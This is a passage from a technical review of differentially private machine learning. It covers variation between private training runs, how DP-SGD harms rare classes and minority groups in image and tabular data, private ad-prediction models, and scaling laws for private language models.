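Averaging the weights with β = 0.99 reduces the typical distance from the best weight in the steep direction from 0.11 to 0.03, but barely changes it in the flat direction. In this model, noise in steep and flat directions adds equally to the loss, but disagreement on unusual inputs comes mostly from the flat ones. Averaging should therefore improve accuracy more than it stabilises the answers for unusual people. A larger β also reduces noise in the flat directions, but it averages over more steps. At 0.999 it covers roughly the last thousand steps, which in a private run of a few thousand includes weights from when the model had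 learned much less.

Results from ordinary training also suggest that averaging makes runs differ less. Li and Gu (2025), in *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average*, prove that in linear regression, the part of the error due to randomness is always smaller with the moving average than without averaging. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that averaging reduces noise in the weights of neural networks and can replace the last phase of training, in which the learning rate falls almost to zero. Skipping that phase would be especially useful in private training, where every extra step requires more noise. However, De and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy rather than the spread between runs, so the case for a smaller spread between private runs rests mainly on theory and on ordinary training.

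Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models would also reduce disagreement, and in every direction. But each model would use part of the privacy budget. By the scaling rule, 25 models with a joint ε of 5 would each have to be trained at about ε = 1.

### Models with the same ε memorise different amounts

The privacy a model provides in practice also varies between runs. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD or a private version of Adam, adjusting σ so that every run had the same stated ε. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and trained each combination with three or four seeds. To exclude models that had learned nothing, they kept only those with at least 90% of the best model's improvement on held-out text.

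They then measured how much the models had memorised. For GPT-2 models trained on 33,508 emails from the energy company Enron, the secrets were 13 strings such as signature lines with phone numbers. The score was the length of the secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt that made the model produce it, so higher scores mean stronger memorisation. For Llama-2 models trained on profiles of fictional authors, the score was the share of authors whose genre the model could name.

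Models with the same ε differed greatly in how much they memorised. At ε = 8, some Llama-2 models named the genre for over 80% of the authors, and others did so for very few. For the GPT-2 models, Hu and colleagues separated the effect of the seed from that of the settings. The table gives standard deviations of the memorisation score.

| Model | What changed | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
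| Small GPT-2 | Seed | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Small GPT-2 | Settings | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Large GPT-2 | Seed | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Large GPT-2 | Settings | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Changing the seed usually produced about half as much variation in memorisation as changing the settings. Both kinds of variation shrank as ε fell and privacy strengthened, probably because models memorise little at small ε, so there is little to vary. Disagreement between predictions usually grows as ε falls, and the small GPT-2 models followed this pattern. The average distance between two models' predicted word probabilities was 0.102 at ε = 8 and 0.124 at ε = 1.

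Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates each consistently increased memorisation at a fixed ε, and the learning rate had the largest effect. These changes also usually improve accuracy, so tuning for accuracy can weaken privacy in practice without changing the reported ε. For the same total computation, however, larger batches with fewer steps led to less memorisation.

These results are consistent with the formal guarantee. ε limits the influence of one email, but each Enron secret appeared in 24 to 925 emails, and differential privacy allows a model to learn what many records have in common. The stated ε values are also nominal, because Hu and colleagues shuffled their batches but used the privacy accounting for Poisson sampling.

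This variation complicates the use of ε as a safety standard. Suppose a regulator tests one model at ε = 4, finds that it reveals no secrets, and approves all models with ε of 4 or less. Another model at ε = 3, trained with a higher learning rate or an unlucky seed, could still reveal more than the one that passed.

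## Experiments on imbalanced data

A model trained with DP-SGD can fail to identify any examples of a rare class while its overall accuracy looks respectable. Most of the usual remedies for imbalance either use too much of the privacy budget or recover only part of the loss. Some experiments make a label rare, so that a constant predictor looks accurate, while others make a group of people rare but keep both labels common, so that the imbalance doesn't help a constant predictor.

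### Early results on faces

The 2019 paper that described "the poor become poorer" studied minorities making up 0.01% to 5% of the data, at ε between 3 and 10. In one experiment, a private model that classified gender from photographs was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones. Berrada and colleagues reported the accuracy gap as roughly 12 percentage points for faces and 2.5 for handwritten digits.

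In *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020), Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested milder imbalance. They fine-tuned a pretrained network to detect smiles in 30,000 photographs of celebrities and varied the share of men from 30% (9,000 photographs) down to 0.1% (30 photographs). Exactly half of the training photographs showed a smile, so a model that always gives the same answer should score about 50%.

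With 10% men, overall accuracy was 91.7% without privacy, 87.5% at ε = 16.2, 85.6% at ε = 4.98 and 71.1% at ε = 1.15. With 30% men, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 points at both ε = 16.2 and ε = 4.98. With 0.1% men, it widened the gap by 19 points at ε = 16.2 and 52 points at ε = 4.98. If women were 52 points ahead, fewer than half of the predictions for men were correct, which is worse than always predicting the same label on balanced data. Farrand and colleagues do not explain this result or report how much accuracy varied across repeated runs.

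The gap between groups did not grow steadily as privacy became stronger. Except at the most extreme imbalance, the gap at ε = 1.15 was the closest to the gap without privacy. In a separate test with 30% men and clipping thresholds of 1, 5 and 10, the strictest privacy budget again gave the smallest gap, 4.2 points. The likely reason is that heavy noise made the model inaccurate for all groups, so a small gap is weak evidence of fairness unless accuracy is also high.

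The training settings may have enlarged the effect. With batches of only 32 photographs and σ between 0.5 and 1.5, the noise-batch ratio was 0.016 to 0.047, or 25 to 80 times the ratio in the CIFAR-10 baseline at ε = 8. A low learning rate lets some of this noise cancel, but later work on private image training would have used much larger batches.

### Removing cats from CIFAR-10

Berrada and colleagues trained a 40-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, after reducing one class to 50%, 25% or 10% of its images. They did this separately for cats, the hardest class, and cars, an easy one. The test set stayed balanced, so a model that always predicts the same class scores 10%, and one that never predicts "cat" can still reach 90%.

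With about 500 cat images left, roughly 1% of the training set, the private model misclassified every cat because it never predicted that class. Its overall accuracy was about 75%, so it classified about 83% of the images in the other nine classes correctly. With 25% or 50% of the cat images left, private models recognised about as many cats as non-private models with the same overall accuracy.

For cars, the private model also matched non-private ones at 25% and 50%. At 10%, non-private models with the same overall accuracy recognised far more of the cars than the private model did. Accuracy therefore dropped on an easy class too, and lower overall accuracy does not explain the drop.

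At ε = 8, private training of this network broke down for a class when its number of images fell to somewhere between about 500 and 1,250. The limit on a class's accumulated signal depends on its number of examples multiplied by ε. If that limit explains the breakdown, it would occur at ε = 1 between about 4,000 and 10,000 images. This extrapolation is rough because the experiments on rare classes used only one privacy budget, and Berrada and colleagues report no spread for them.

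They do report the spread for balanced classes, from 50 runs per privacy budget. Overall accuracy ranged from 77% to 81% at ε = 8 and from 50% to 55% at ε = 1. Accuracy on individual classes varied so much that it was unclear which class was worst. In some runs, the model found only about 45% of the cats, and about 82% of the images it labeled as cats were cats. It therefore labeled only about 550 images as cats, although the test set contained 1,000. In other runs, it labeled too many images as cats and too few as dogs.

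Non-private models stopped early at the same overall accuracy did not vary in this way. A single private run is therefore an unreliable measure of the harm to a class, even when its overall accuracy is typical. Averaging the weights over time reduced the variation, and so did scoring each class by F1, which combines the share of the class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

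The order of difficulty also depended on the privacy budget. Excluding cats and birds, deer was the worst class when ε was below 4 and dog was the worst above it, consistently across seeds. Collecting more images for the class that is worst at ε = 1 may therefore not help the class that is worst in a model released at ε = 8.

### Eight small datasets with rare positives

Rosenblatt and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of methods for rare labels, using eight public datasets with imbalance ratios from 8.6 to 130. Each dataset's size and ratio determine its number of positives and the score of a classifier that always predicts "no".

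| Dataset | Records | Features | Positives, about | Share | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 336 | 7 | 35 | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| abalone | 4,177 | 10 | 390 | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| car_eval_34 | 1,728 | 21 | 133 | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| solar_flare_m0 | 1,389 | 32 | 69 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| car_eval_4 | 1,728 | 21 | 64 | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| yeast_me2 | 1,484 | 8 | 51 | 3.4% | 96.6% |
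| mammography | 11,183 | 6 | 260 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| abalone_19 | 4,177 | 10 | 32 | 0.8% | 99.2% |

In every row, the constant predictor has a balanced accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.5.

They compared four private methods at ε = 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5:

- Logistic regression with objective perturbation, which adds one random term to the loss before training.
- The same method with class weights.
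- FTTransformer, a neural network for tables, trained by DP-SGD with class weights.
- GEM, which generates private synthetic data, followed by XGBoost, a standard tree-based classifier that needs no further noise.

Rosenblatt and colleagues ran each setting with ten seeds, and each seed changed both the data split and the starting weights. They ranked the four methods from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) for each dataset and privacy budget, then averaged the ranks.

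| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall on positives | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM and XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.45 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
| Logistic regression | 2.77 | 2.89 | 2.62 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Weighted logistic regression | 3.19 | 2.59 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| DP-SGD transformer | 2.89 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 3.70 | 3.37 |

Synthetic data ranked first on every metric except recall, and the DP-SGD model ranked last on every metric except AUC. Recall is a weak measure on its own, because a model that labels everyone positive has a recall of 100%. A noisy boundary that labels many people positive can therefore rank well on recall. Ranks also don't show how far apart the methods are or whether any of them beats the constant predictor.

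The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of DP-SGD. Rosenblatt and colleagues say the transformer performs strongly without privacy, but their non-private results are mixed. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the ten seeds for six of the datasets. The "SMOTE" column shows results after adding interpolated positive examples to balance the classes before training.

| Dataset, no privacy | Logistic regression | With class weights | With SMOTE | Weighted transformer |
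|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| abalone | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| car_eval_34 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| solar_flare_m0 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| car_eval_4 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| yeast_me2 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

On four of the six datasets, the transformer was barely better than a constant predictor even without privacy, so noise cannot be the main reason it failed there. The two car evaluation datasets are a fairer test of its effect, since the transformer learns them almost perfectly without noise.

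The table also shows that logistic regression can collapse without differential privacy. On abalone and yeast_me2, it found no positives in any of the ten splits, although its AUC was 0.81 and 0.88. It ranked the records well, but its decision threshold was in the wrong place.

Other choices favoured some methods over others. The private models ran with default settings, which avoids unreported privacy loss from tuning but probably hurts DP-SGD most, because it is sensitive to its settings. The private logistic regressions satisfied the stricter guarantee with δ = 0, while GEM and DP-SGD were allowed a small δ. The best method combined synthetic data with XGBoost, which was often the stronger classifier even without privacy, so its lead does not show how much the synthetic data alone helped.

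### What failure looks like in two dimensions

Rosenblatt and colleagues also drew decision boundaries for 1,000 artificial points. About 90% were negatives centred on (0, 0) and 10% were positives centred on (4, 4), both with a standard deviation of 2 along each axis. Without privacy, every classifier had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97.

At ε = 1, the transformer trained with DP-SGD classified every point in the plane as negative. Private logistic regression produced a boundary with the labels on the wrong sides. The synthetic-data method produced a recognisable boundary, though it was worse than that of non-private XGBoost with SMOTE.

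The first two failures have very different accuracies. The model that always answers "no" is right about 90% of the time. A flipped boundary halfway between the two centres would be right only about 8% of the time, because the correct version would be right about 92% of the time. The flipped model is still more informative, since reversing its answers would make it useful. The picture shows one fitted model per method, and with another draw of the noise the logistic regression might not have been flipped.

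### Copying and interpolating the rare class

Oversampling multiplies ε by the number of copies of each positive record, about 33 when 3% of the records are positive. To guarantee ε = 1 for those records, a trainer has to train at about ε = 0.03, which by the scaling rule takes 33 times as much noise. The copies also make the positives' signal 33 times as strong, which only offsets the extra noise. The negatives' signal stays the same, so oversampling balances the classes by making the common one harder to learn.

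SMOTE increases the privacy loss far more. It usually interpolates between a positive example and one of its five nearest neighbours, and the privacy loss depends on how many positives can share the same near neighbour. Rosenblatt and colleagues bound that number with the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. They approximate it as 2^(0.4042d) for d features, which is about 1,100 when d is 25. Dividing this by five gives roughly the factor of 213 by which SMOTE multiplies ε in their example. Training would have to run at ε = 0.0047 to reach a true ε of 1.

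Even 213 may be too low, because the approximation describes how the kissing number grows in very high dimensions, and the exact value in 24 dimensions is 196,560. In a real dataset, the number of positives is a more reliable limit on how many neighbours one record can have. Without privacy, SMOTE is the most effective remedy in several rows of the table, but it is also the least suited to private training.

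Bagging trains many models on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by voting. Earlier work had argued that the random subsets alone provide differential privacy, but Rosenblatt and colleagues show that this guarantee is useless in practice. Under the earlier work's formulas, ten models trained on 1,000 records each from the mammography data would have ε ≈ 0.9 but δ ≈ 0.59, because a record has about a 59% chance of landing in at least one subset, where nothing protects it. Training every model privately fixes the guarantee, but the models must then share one privacy budget, and each subset contains only a few positives.

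### Class weights

Objective perturbation doesn't clip gradients, so its class weights keep their effect, unlike those in DP-SGD. However, the privacy proof of Rosenblatt and colleagues requires every weight to be at most 1, so balancing the classes means shrinking the weights of the negatives rather than enlarging those of the positives.

If each positive has weight 1 and each negative has weight 1/r, where r is the ratio of negatives to positives, the weights add up to twice the number of positives. For the mammography data, the total is about 520, compared with 11,183 when every example has weight 1. The random term in the loss stays the same size, so it is about 21 times as large relative to the data.

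The rankings fit this account. Weighting improved the average rank of private logistic regression on balanced accuracy from 2.89 to 2.59, because it corrected the threshold. It worsened the average rank on AUC from 2.77 to 3.19, which suggests that the extra relative noise damaged the ordering of the records. Someone who can choose a threshold after training may therefore do better without the weights, as long as that choice is also private.

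### Balanced synthetic data

The synthetic-data method uses its whole privacy budget to learn a distribution. GEM selects statistics of the table that its current model reproduces badly, measures them with noise, and trains a small network to generate data that match the noisy measurements. The trainer then samples equal numbers of positives and negatives from the network. Drawing more samples is post-processing, so unlike copying examples, it uses no additional privacy budget.

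The method adds no information about the rare class, because the synthetic positives are based on noisy statistics of the same few real ones. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that at small ε it performed best and was most stable on mammography and abalone, the two datasets with the most positives. The absolute number of positives mattered more than the class ratio in these experiments, as expected from the calculations for DP-SGD. The method improved with a larger privacy budget on all eight datasets.

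GEM is limited to tables with few features, so Rosenblatt and colleagues chose datasets small enough for it. Training the generators still took more than 50 GPU hours, while the logistic regressions took seconds. The researchers recommend weighted logistic regression for tables with more features.

### Class averages and unequal budgets

With a good public encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of features, a trainer can skip private training. The trainer scales every feature list to length 1, adds up the lists in each class, and adds noise once to each sum. It then assigns a new input to the class whose noisy sum points in the direction most similar to the input's features. Each record affects only one sum, by a length of at most 1. Because this method uses no gradients, the common class's gradients cannot outweigh the rare class's, and comparing directions does not weight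 classes by their frequency.

The number of examples in a class still matters. With 512 features, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula gives σ ≈ 4.8, so the noise added to each class's sum has a norm of about 110. Dividing by the number of examples leaves noise of about 0.22 for a class of 500 and 2.2 for a class of 50. The average feature vector has a norm of at most 1, so the average should be usable for the larger class and is probably lost in the noise for the smaller one. DP-SGD has the same limit, but with millions of weights instead of 512 features. Accuracy depends mostly on the public encoder, and if its features do not separate the classes, reducing the noise will not help.

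A trainer can also give rare records a larger privacy budget (ε) than common ones, by sampling them more often or clipping them at a higher threshold. Since the signal limit depends on the number of examples times ε, tripling ε for a class has about the same effect as tripling its size. But the people with the rare label may be patients with a disease, who have the most to lose from a leak. If the budget depends on the label, anyone who learns a person's budget also learns their label, so the budgets must stay secret.

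### Rare outcomes in tables, 2026

In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) moved the training to public data. Their model, PrivTab, learns to classify new rows from millions of simulated tables, with the privacy noise already present during this pretraining. Given a real table, it limits each row's contribution, adds noise to a compact summary and makes every prediction from that summary. Because it doesn't train on the private data, it has no clipped gradients and no settings to tune.

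The experiments used 33 datasets with ten random splits each. Privacy budgets are given as μ, where detecting one record is at least as hard as telling a standard normal distribution from one shifted by μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 0.1 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.34 and μ = 1.6 to ε ≈ 7.6. The guarantee covers replacing a record, which is stricter than adding or removing one at the same ε.

Some of the 33 datasets are strongly imbalanced. In the Taiwanese bankruptcy data, 3.2% of the companies went bankrupt, and in the Polish data 6.9%. In the seismic data, 6.6% of the shifts in a coal mine were hazardous, and in the insurance data (COIL2000), 6.0% of the customers bought a caravan policy. The table compares PrivTab with logistic regression trained with a private version of Adam. The brackets show 95% intervals for the average over the ten splits.

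| Dataset | PrivTab, ε ≈ 0.34 | PrivTab, ε ≈ 7.6 | Logistic regression, ε ≈ 0.34 | Logistic regression, ε ≈ 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese bankruptcy | 0.80 (0.76–0.83) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 0.67 (0.59–0.74) | 0.88 (0.86–0.91) |
| Polish bankruptcy | 0.73 (0.69–0.76) | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.70 (0.64–0.76) | 0.80 (0.78–0.81) |
| Seismic hazards | 0.73 (0.71–0.75) | 0.76 (0.74–0.78) | 0.56 (0.49–0.61) | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) |
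| Caravan insurance | 0.63 (0.61–0.64) | 0.70 (0.69–0.71) | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.66 (0.64–0.67) |

PrivTab had the higher average AUC in most of these comparisons, and its results usually varied less between splits. On the seismic data at the smaller privacy budget, the AUC interval for logistic regression includes 0.5, so there is no firm evidence that it did better than chance.

These results look better under AUC than under log loss. Alrawajfeh and colleagues report log loss but do not compare it with the log loss from predicting the base rate for every example, which can be calculated from the class shares.

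| Dataset | Constant forecast | PrivTab, ε ≈ 0.34 | PrivTab, ε ≈ 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese bankruptcy | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.132 |
| Polish bankruptcy | 0.252 | 0.242 | 0.250 |
| Seismic hazards | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.237 |
| Caravan insurance | 0.226 | 0.228 | 0.231 |

On the insurance data, PrivTab ranked customers usefully, with an AUC of up to 0.70, but its predicted probabilities were inaccurate enough to do slightly worse than the constant forecast at both privacy budgets. On the other datasets, it improved on the constant forecast by at most 8%.

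Privacy harmed logistic regression's predicted probabilities much more than its ranking of records. Across all 33 datasets, private logistic regression's log loss averaged about twice that of the non-private version at ε ≈ 7.6 and more than seven times at ε ≈ 0.34. Its AUC was only 0.02 lower at ε ≈ 7.6 and 0.09 lower at ε ≈ 0.34. A clipping threshold of 0.1 may contribute, since a low threshold distorts the predicted base rate without necessarily changing the order of the records. Alrawajfeh and colleagues did not test that explanation.

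Unlike most comparisons, theirs counted the baselines' search over learning rates against their privacy budget. However, all methods standardised the features with exact averages from the private data, which makes the comparison less strict than most in that respect. PrivTab's lead shrinks with more data and a larger privacy budget. At ε ≈ 7.6, a small private neural network had a slightly higher average AUC across the 33 datasets.

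### Whether the harm is inherent

Berrada and colleagues argue that the extra harm to minorities in earlier work came largely from poor accuracy, which better training can fix. On balanced CIFAR-10, their private model reached 81% accuracy and did worse on its hardest class than a non-private model that reached 93%. When they stopped the non-private training early, at about 80%, the two models did equally well on their worst class. Throughout training, private models matched or beat non-private ones on the worst class at the same overall accuracy.

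The comparison at equal accuracy shows that DP-SGD does not hurt the worst class more than low accuracy alone would. But without private training, people in that class would have had the 93% model, not one stopped early, so they are still worse off. Private training avoids this harm only if it closes the accuracy gap.

On chest X-rays, fine-tuning a pretrained network with differential privacy nearly matched non-private performance. On the MIMIC-CXR dataset, average AUC was 0.795 at ε = 8 and 0.811 without privacy. Berrada and colleagues also compared patient groups by age, sex, race and insurance, averaging over 20 runs. The differences in AUC between a group and the whole population were about as large with privacy as without. The change in this difference varied more for small groups, but its average was near zero.

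Results were less consistent at smaller budgets. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest gap between a group and the population shrank as ε rose from 0.5 to 8. Non-private models had larger gaps than private ones across age and insurance groups, but smaller gaps across sex and race groups. The CheXpert X-rays showed no systematic harm from privacy either.

These tests could miss an important harm because AUC ignores the decision threshold. A model that underestimates the risk of every patient in a group can miss more disease in that group while its AUC for the group stays the same. Berrada and colleagues chose AUC to avoid tuning thresholds and acknowledge that it isn't enough to judge fairness. The patient groups also contain both sick and healthy people, so the results do not apply to rare labels, where clipping pushes the threshold in one direction.

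Some harm is unavoidable. If only one training image shows a cat, a model with a strong guarantee must behave almost as if that image did not exist. Berrada and colleagues also cite a proof that, under differential privacy with δ = 0, no classifier of non-trivial accuracy can have exactly equal true-positive rates across groups. In their own experiments with 500 cats and 500 cars, a loss remains at equal overall accuracy, even with a modern training recipe and a large ε.

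The disparities that Farrand and colleagues found with 9,000 men in the data could therefore plausibly shrink with larger batches and better settings, but 30 men are too few for a privately trained model to learn much about men under any known settings. Nobody has established in general how small a class can be before better tuning stops helping. That size depends on the privacy budget, the network, the pretraining data and the difficulty of the class, and each private run used to search for it uses up part of the same budget.

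## Evidence from advertising data and large language models

Advertising companies and language-model developers train on millions to billions of examples, far more than the image benchmarks contain. At that scale, DP-SGD produces useful models at privacy budgets where small datasets yield almost nothing useful, provided that computing power grows with the data. Privately trained models still perform worse than non-private ones. Ad models rank examples less accurately even at ε = 50, and a language model that Google trained privately from scratch performs about as well as non-private models did five years earlier.

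### Predicting clicks and conversions

Advertisers use predicted probabilities to decide how much to bid for an ad slot. A click model estimates the chance that a user clicks on an ad, and a conversion model estimates the chance that a click leads to a purchase or another useful action. Both events are usually rare, so accuracy is not very informative and researchers report AUC.

Studies on advertising data often measure the accuracy lost to privacy as relative AUC loss, the percentage by which a private model's AUC loss (1 − AUC) exceeds that of the non-private model. On a public click dataset from the ad company Criteo, the non-private AUC loss is 0.194. A constant predictor has an AUC loss of 0.5, which is a relative loss of 157%, so a model with a relative loss of 16% is about a tenth of the way from the non-private model to chance.

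Many engineers considered DP-SGD infeasible for ads until Denison, Ghazi and colleagues tested it on three tasks in *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2023). Ad models have large tables of weights for categories such as websites or products. Each example uses only a few rows of these tables, but DP-SGD adds noise to every row at every step. The paper's results are averages over five runs.

| ε | Clicks, relative AUC loss | Conversions, relative AUC loss | Number of conversions, increase in log loss |
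|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 10.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 60.6% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 41.2% |

The click result at ε = 0.5 is good, but it doesn't test very rare positives, because Criteo removed many of the non-clicks from the public data, leaving clicks as about a quarter of the examples. The conversion data are proprietary, and Denison and colleagues do not disclose the non-private AUC for them, so outsiders cannot convert the percentages back into AUCs. The log loss in the last column depends on the size of the predictions as well as their order, which may be why it suffers more. However, its zero point is arbitrary, so its percentages are hard to compare with the others.

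These results required large batches. With batches of 1,024, eight passes over the data and ε = 0.5, the AUC was 0.750 at C = 1 and exactly 0.500 at C = 30, with no spread between runs. With batches of 16,384 and 64 passes, C = 30 gave 0.774 ± 0.0003 at the same ε. The privacy wall explains much of the improvement at C = 30. For about 32 million training examples, the scaling rule would allow σ ≈ 0.19 with the small batches, far below the range where the rule holds. The refined formula requires σ to be at least 0.54, so the noise-batch ratio is at least 0.0005. With the large batches, σ is about 2.1 and the ratio is only 0.00013.

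Ad models can use such batches because they consist almost entirely of embedding tables and fully connected layers. For these layers, software can calculate the length of each example's gradient without computing the gradient itself, then reweight the losses and compute a single gradient for the batch. On one GPU with batches of 1,024, this method ran 14.1 steps per second, compared with 14.2 for ordinary training. The standard DP-SGD method ran out of memory at a batch size of 64.

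### More passes over the data

Chua, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features*, measured how much extra computation helps DP-SGD. On the Criteo click data, training for 64 passes instead of at most three reduced the relative AUC loss from 22.1% to 9.7% at ε = 1 and from 18.3% to 7.3% at ε = 10. Running 64 passes on their much larger proprietary conversion dataset would have taken too much computation, so a company with more data may not be able to use it fully.

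They also trained a network with about half a million weights to predict conversions in another public Criteo dataset, which covers 16 million ad displays over 30 days. The table shows relative AUC loss under a guarantee that covers all of a user's records, with one example kept per user. Figures are means over three runs, with standard deviations. The methods in the other columns have weaker guarantees than DP-SGD.

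| ε | DP-SGD, everything protected | Some features public | Labels only, sensitive features dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 ± 0.8% | 11.4 ± 0.4% | 33.5 ± 0.7% |
| 3 | 8.8 ± 0.1% | 4.0 ± 0.4% | 14.7 ± 0.4% |
| 10 | 7.2 ± 0.2% | 2.9 ± 0.4% | 13.3 ± 0.5% |
| 50 | 5.4 ± 0.7% | 2.7 ± 0.4% | 13.3 ± 0.4% |

The non-private AUC was 0.841. With DP-SGD, it fell to about 0.822 at ε = 1 and 0.830 at ε = 10. The spread between runs was nearly four times as wide at ε = 1 as at ε = 10, but it was almost as wide at ε = 50 as at ε = 1, and three runs are too few to establish a trend.

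Keeping more examples per user made DP-SGD worse. At ε = 1, the loss rose from 12.4% with one example per user to 21.8% with ten, because a user with ten examples has a tenth of the privacy budget for each. In this case, the extra noise outweighed the benefit of the extra data.

Protecting single examples instead of users gave a loss of 15.1% at ε = 1, worse than the 12.4% under the stronger user-level guarantee. Training length is probably the reason. Chua and colleagues gave all user-level runs as many steps as the largest dataset needed for one pass, so the runs with one example per user went through their smaller dataset several times.

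### What public features give up

Advertisers may already know some of a record, such as the website that showed the ad or the type of browser. Chua and colleagues therefore protect only the label and the sensitive features, such as how recently a user looked at the product. Their method splits the privacy budget between two stages.

1. Flip each label at random with a probability set by the first part of the budget, which is 60% of ε up to a maximum of 3. Drop the sensitive features and train part of the network with ordinary SGD on what remains.
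2. Train the whole network with DP-SGD, using the rest of the budget.

The first stage randomises one bit per example instead of every weight at every step. Anything computed from the flipped labels and the public features is post-processing, so the trainer can make as many passes as needed without clipping or further noise. DP-SGD then only refines a model that already works. At ε = 10, the first stage flips 4.7% of the labels, and the final loss is less than half that of DP-SGD alone. At ε = 1, it flips 35% of them, and the advantage over DP-SGD alone is about the same size as the spread between runs.

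Even a low flipping rate is harmful when positives are rare. If 1% of clicks lead to a conversion, flipping 4.7% of the labels makes five out of six recorded conversions false. Chua and colleagues correct the loss function so that these errors cancel on average, but this does not remove the randomness.

The guarantee is weaker than standard differential privacy at the same ε because it compares datasets that differ only in one record's sensitive features and label. The public features have no protection, so the model may reveal that the training data contained a record with a certain website, time and browser. The size of the gain also depends on which features the trainer declares public. Criteo does not explain what its features mean, so Chua and colleagues chose arbitrarily which ones to treat as sensitive.

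Krichene, Mayoraz and colleagues (2023), in *Private Learning with Public Features*, use a stricter form of the idea, in which an attacker may know the list of ads or films and their properties but not which user saw which one. Their method adds noise to some summary statistics instead of the gradients, and it achieved the best results at the time on two private recommendation benchmarks. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) reports that treating the numerical features of Criteo data as public also improved accuracy over protecting every feature, and that ten passes of pretraining on public features alone helped substantially. The same pretraining helped very little on a dataset of shopping records, so the gain depends on how well the public features predict the outcome.

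### Calibration and newer advertising data

Bidding requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. An advertiser who bids the predicted probability of a sale times its value will overpay if every probability is four times too high, but this error does not change AUC, which depends only on the ranking.

*Privacy Preserving Conversion Modeling in Data Clean Room* (2025) reports this problem for a conversion model that protected only the labels. AUC fell by 2.1% at ε = 5 and by 8.3% at ε = 3. Calibration was 1.4 and 4.0, where 1 normally means that the predicted number of conversions matches the true number. Randomly flipping labels would produce these ratios if about 1.6% of clicks led to a conversion. At ε = 3, flipping turns 4.7% of non-conversions into conversions, which would outnumber the real ones. The models had no correction for the flipping, and adding one should remove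 most of the error.

Sebbar, Odic and colleagues (2025) released *CriteoPrivateAds*, a dataset of 100 million ad displays from 30 days of Criteo's production logs, with more than 100 features grouped by how a browser might restrict access to them. Criteo removed many displays without clicks, so the click rate in the dataset is about 36%, while real rates are often 1% or less. To compensate, a tester has to multiply the weight of each non-click in the loss by about 56 for a target click rate of 1%.

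Sebbar and colleagues compared non-private logistic regression on this dataset with a constant forecast of the average click rate. After reweighting to a click rate of 0.1%, the constant forecast's log loss was only 17% higher than the model's, and at 1% it was 23% higher. A private model whose log loss rose by more than that would be worse than the constant forecast. Alrawajfeh and colleagues ran experiments on smaller tables, where private logistic regression had about twice the non-private log loss at ε ≈ 7.6.

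Sebbar and colleagues publish only non-private baselines for CriteoPrivateAds, and nobody appears to have published DP-SGD results on it as of late 2026. The data also suit example-level guarantees better than user-level ones, because a person's identifier changes every day and a guarantee based on it would cover only one day of that person's activity.

### Scaling laws for private language models

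Developers of language models use scaling laws, which predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text, to decide how to use a computing budget. A common rule for training without privacy is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived scaling laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

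They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights. They ran up to 128,000 steps, at 18 noise levels and without noise. They then used the results to build a function that predicts the loss from the number of weights, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio (σ divided by batch size). A trainer with fixed budgets for privacy, data and computation can use this function to plan a run.

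1. List the combinations of model size M, batch size B and steps T that use up the computing budget, which is about 6 × M × B × S × T operations for sequences of S tokens.
2. For each combination, use a privacy accountant to find the noise-batch ratio that meets the privacy budget for a dataset of N people.
3. Look up the predicted loss and choose the combination with the lowest.

McKenna and colleagues compared three plans that each use 10¹⁹ operations on data from 10 million people. The noise figures below are calculated from the scaling rule for σ and its refinement, with ε = 1 and C = 1. The figures in the first two rows are lower limits, because the refined formula understates the noise when σ is small.

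| Weights | Batch size | Steps | Noise-batch ratio | Noise length per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 335 million | 1,295 | 7,500 | At least 0.00033 | At least 6.1 |
| 41 million | 15,879 | 5,000 | At least 0.00006 | At least 0.4 |
| 4.5 million | 283,061 | 2,500 | 0.00003 | 0.06 |

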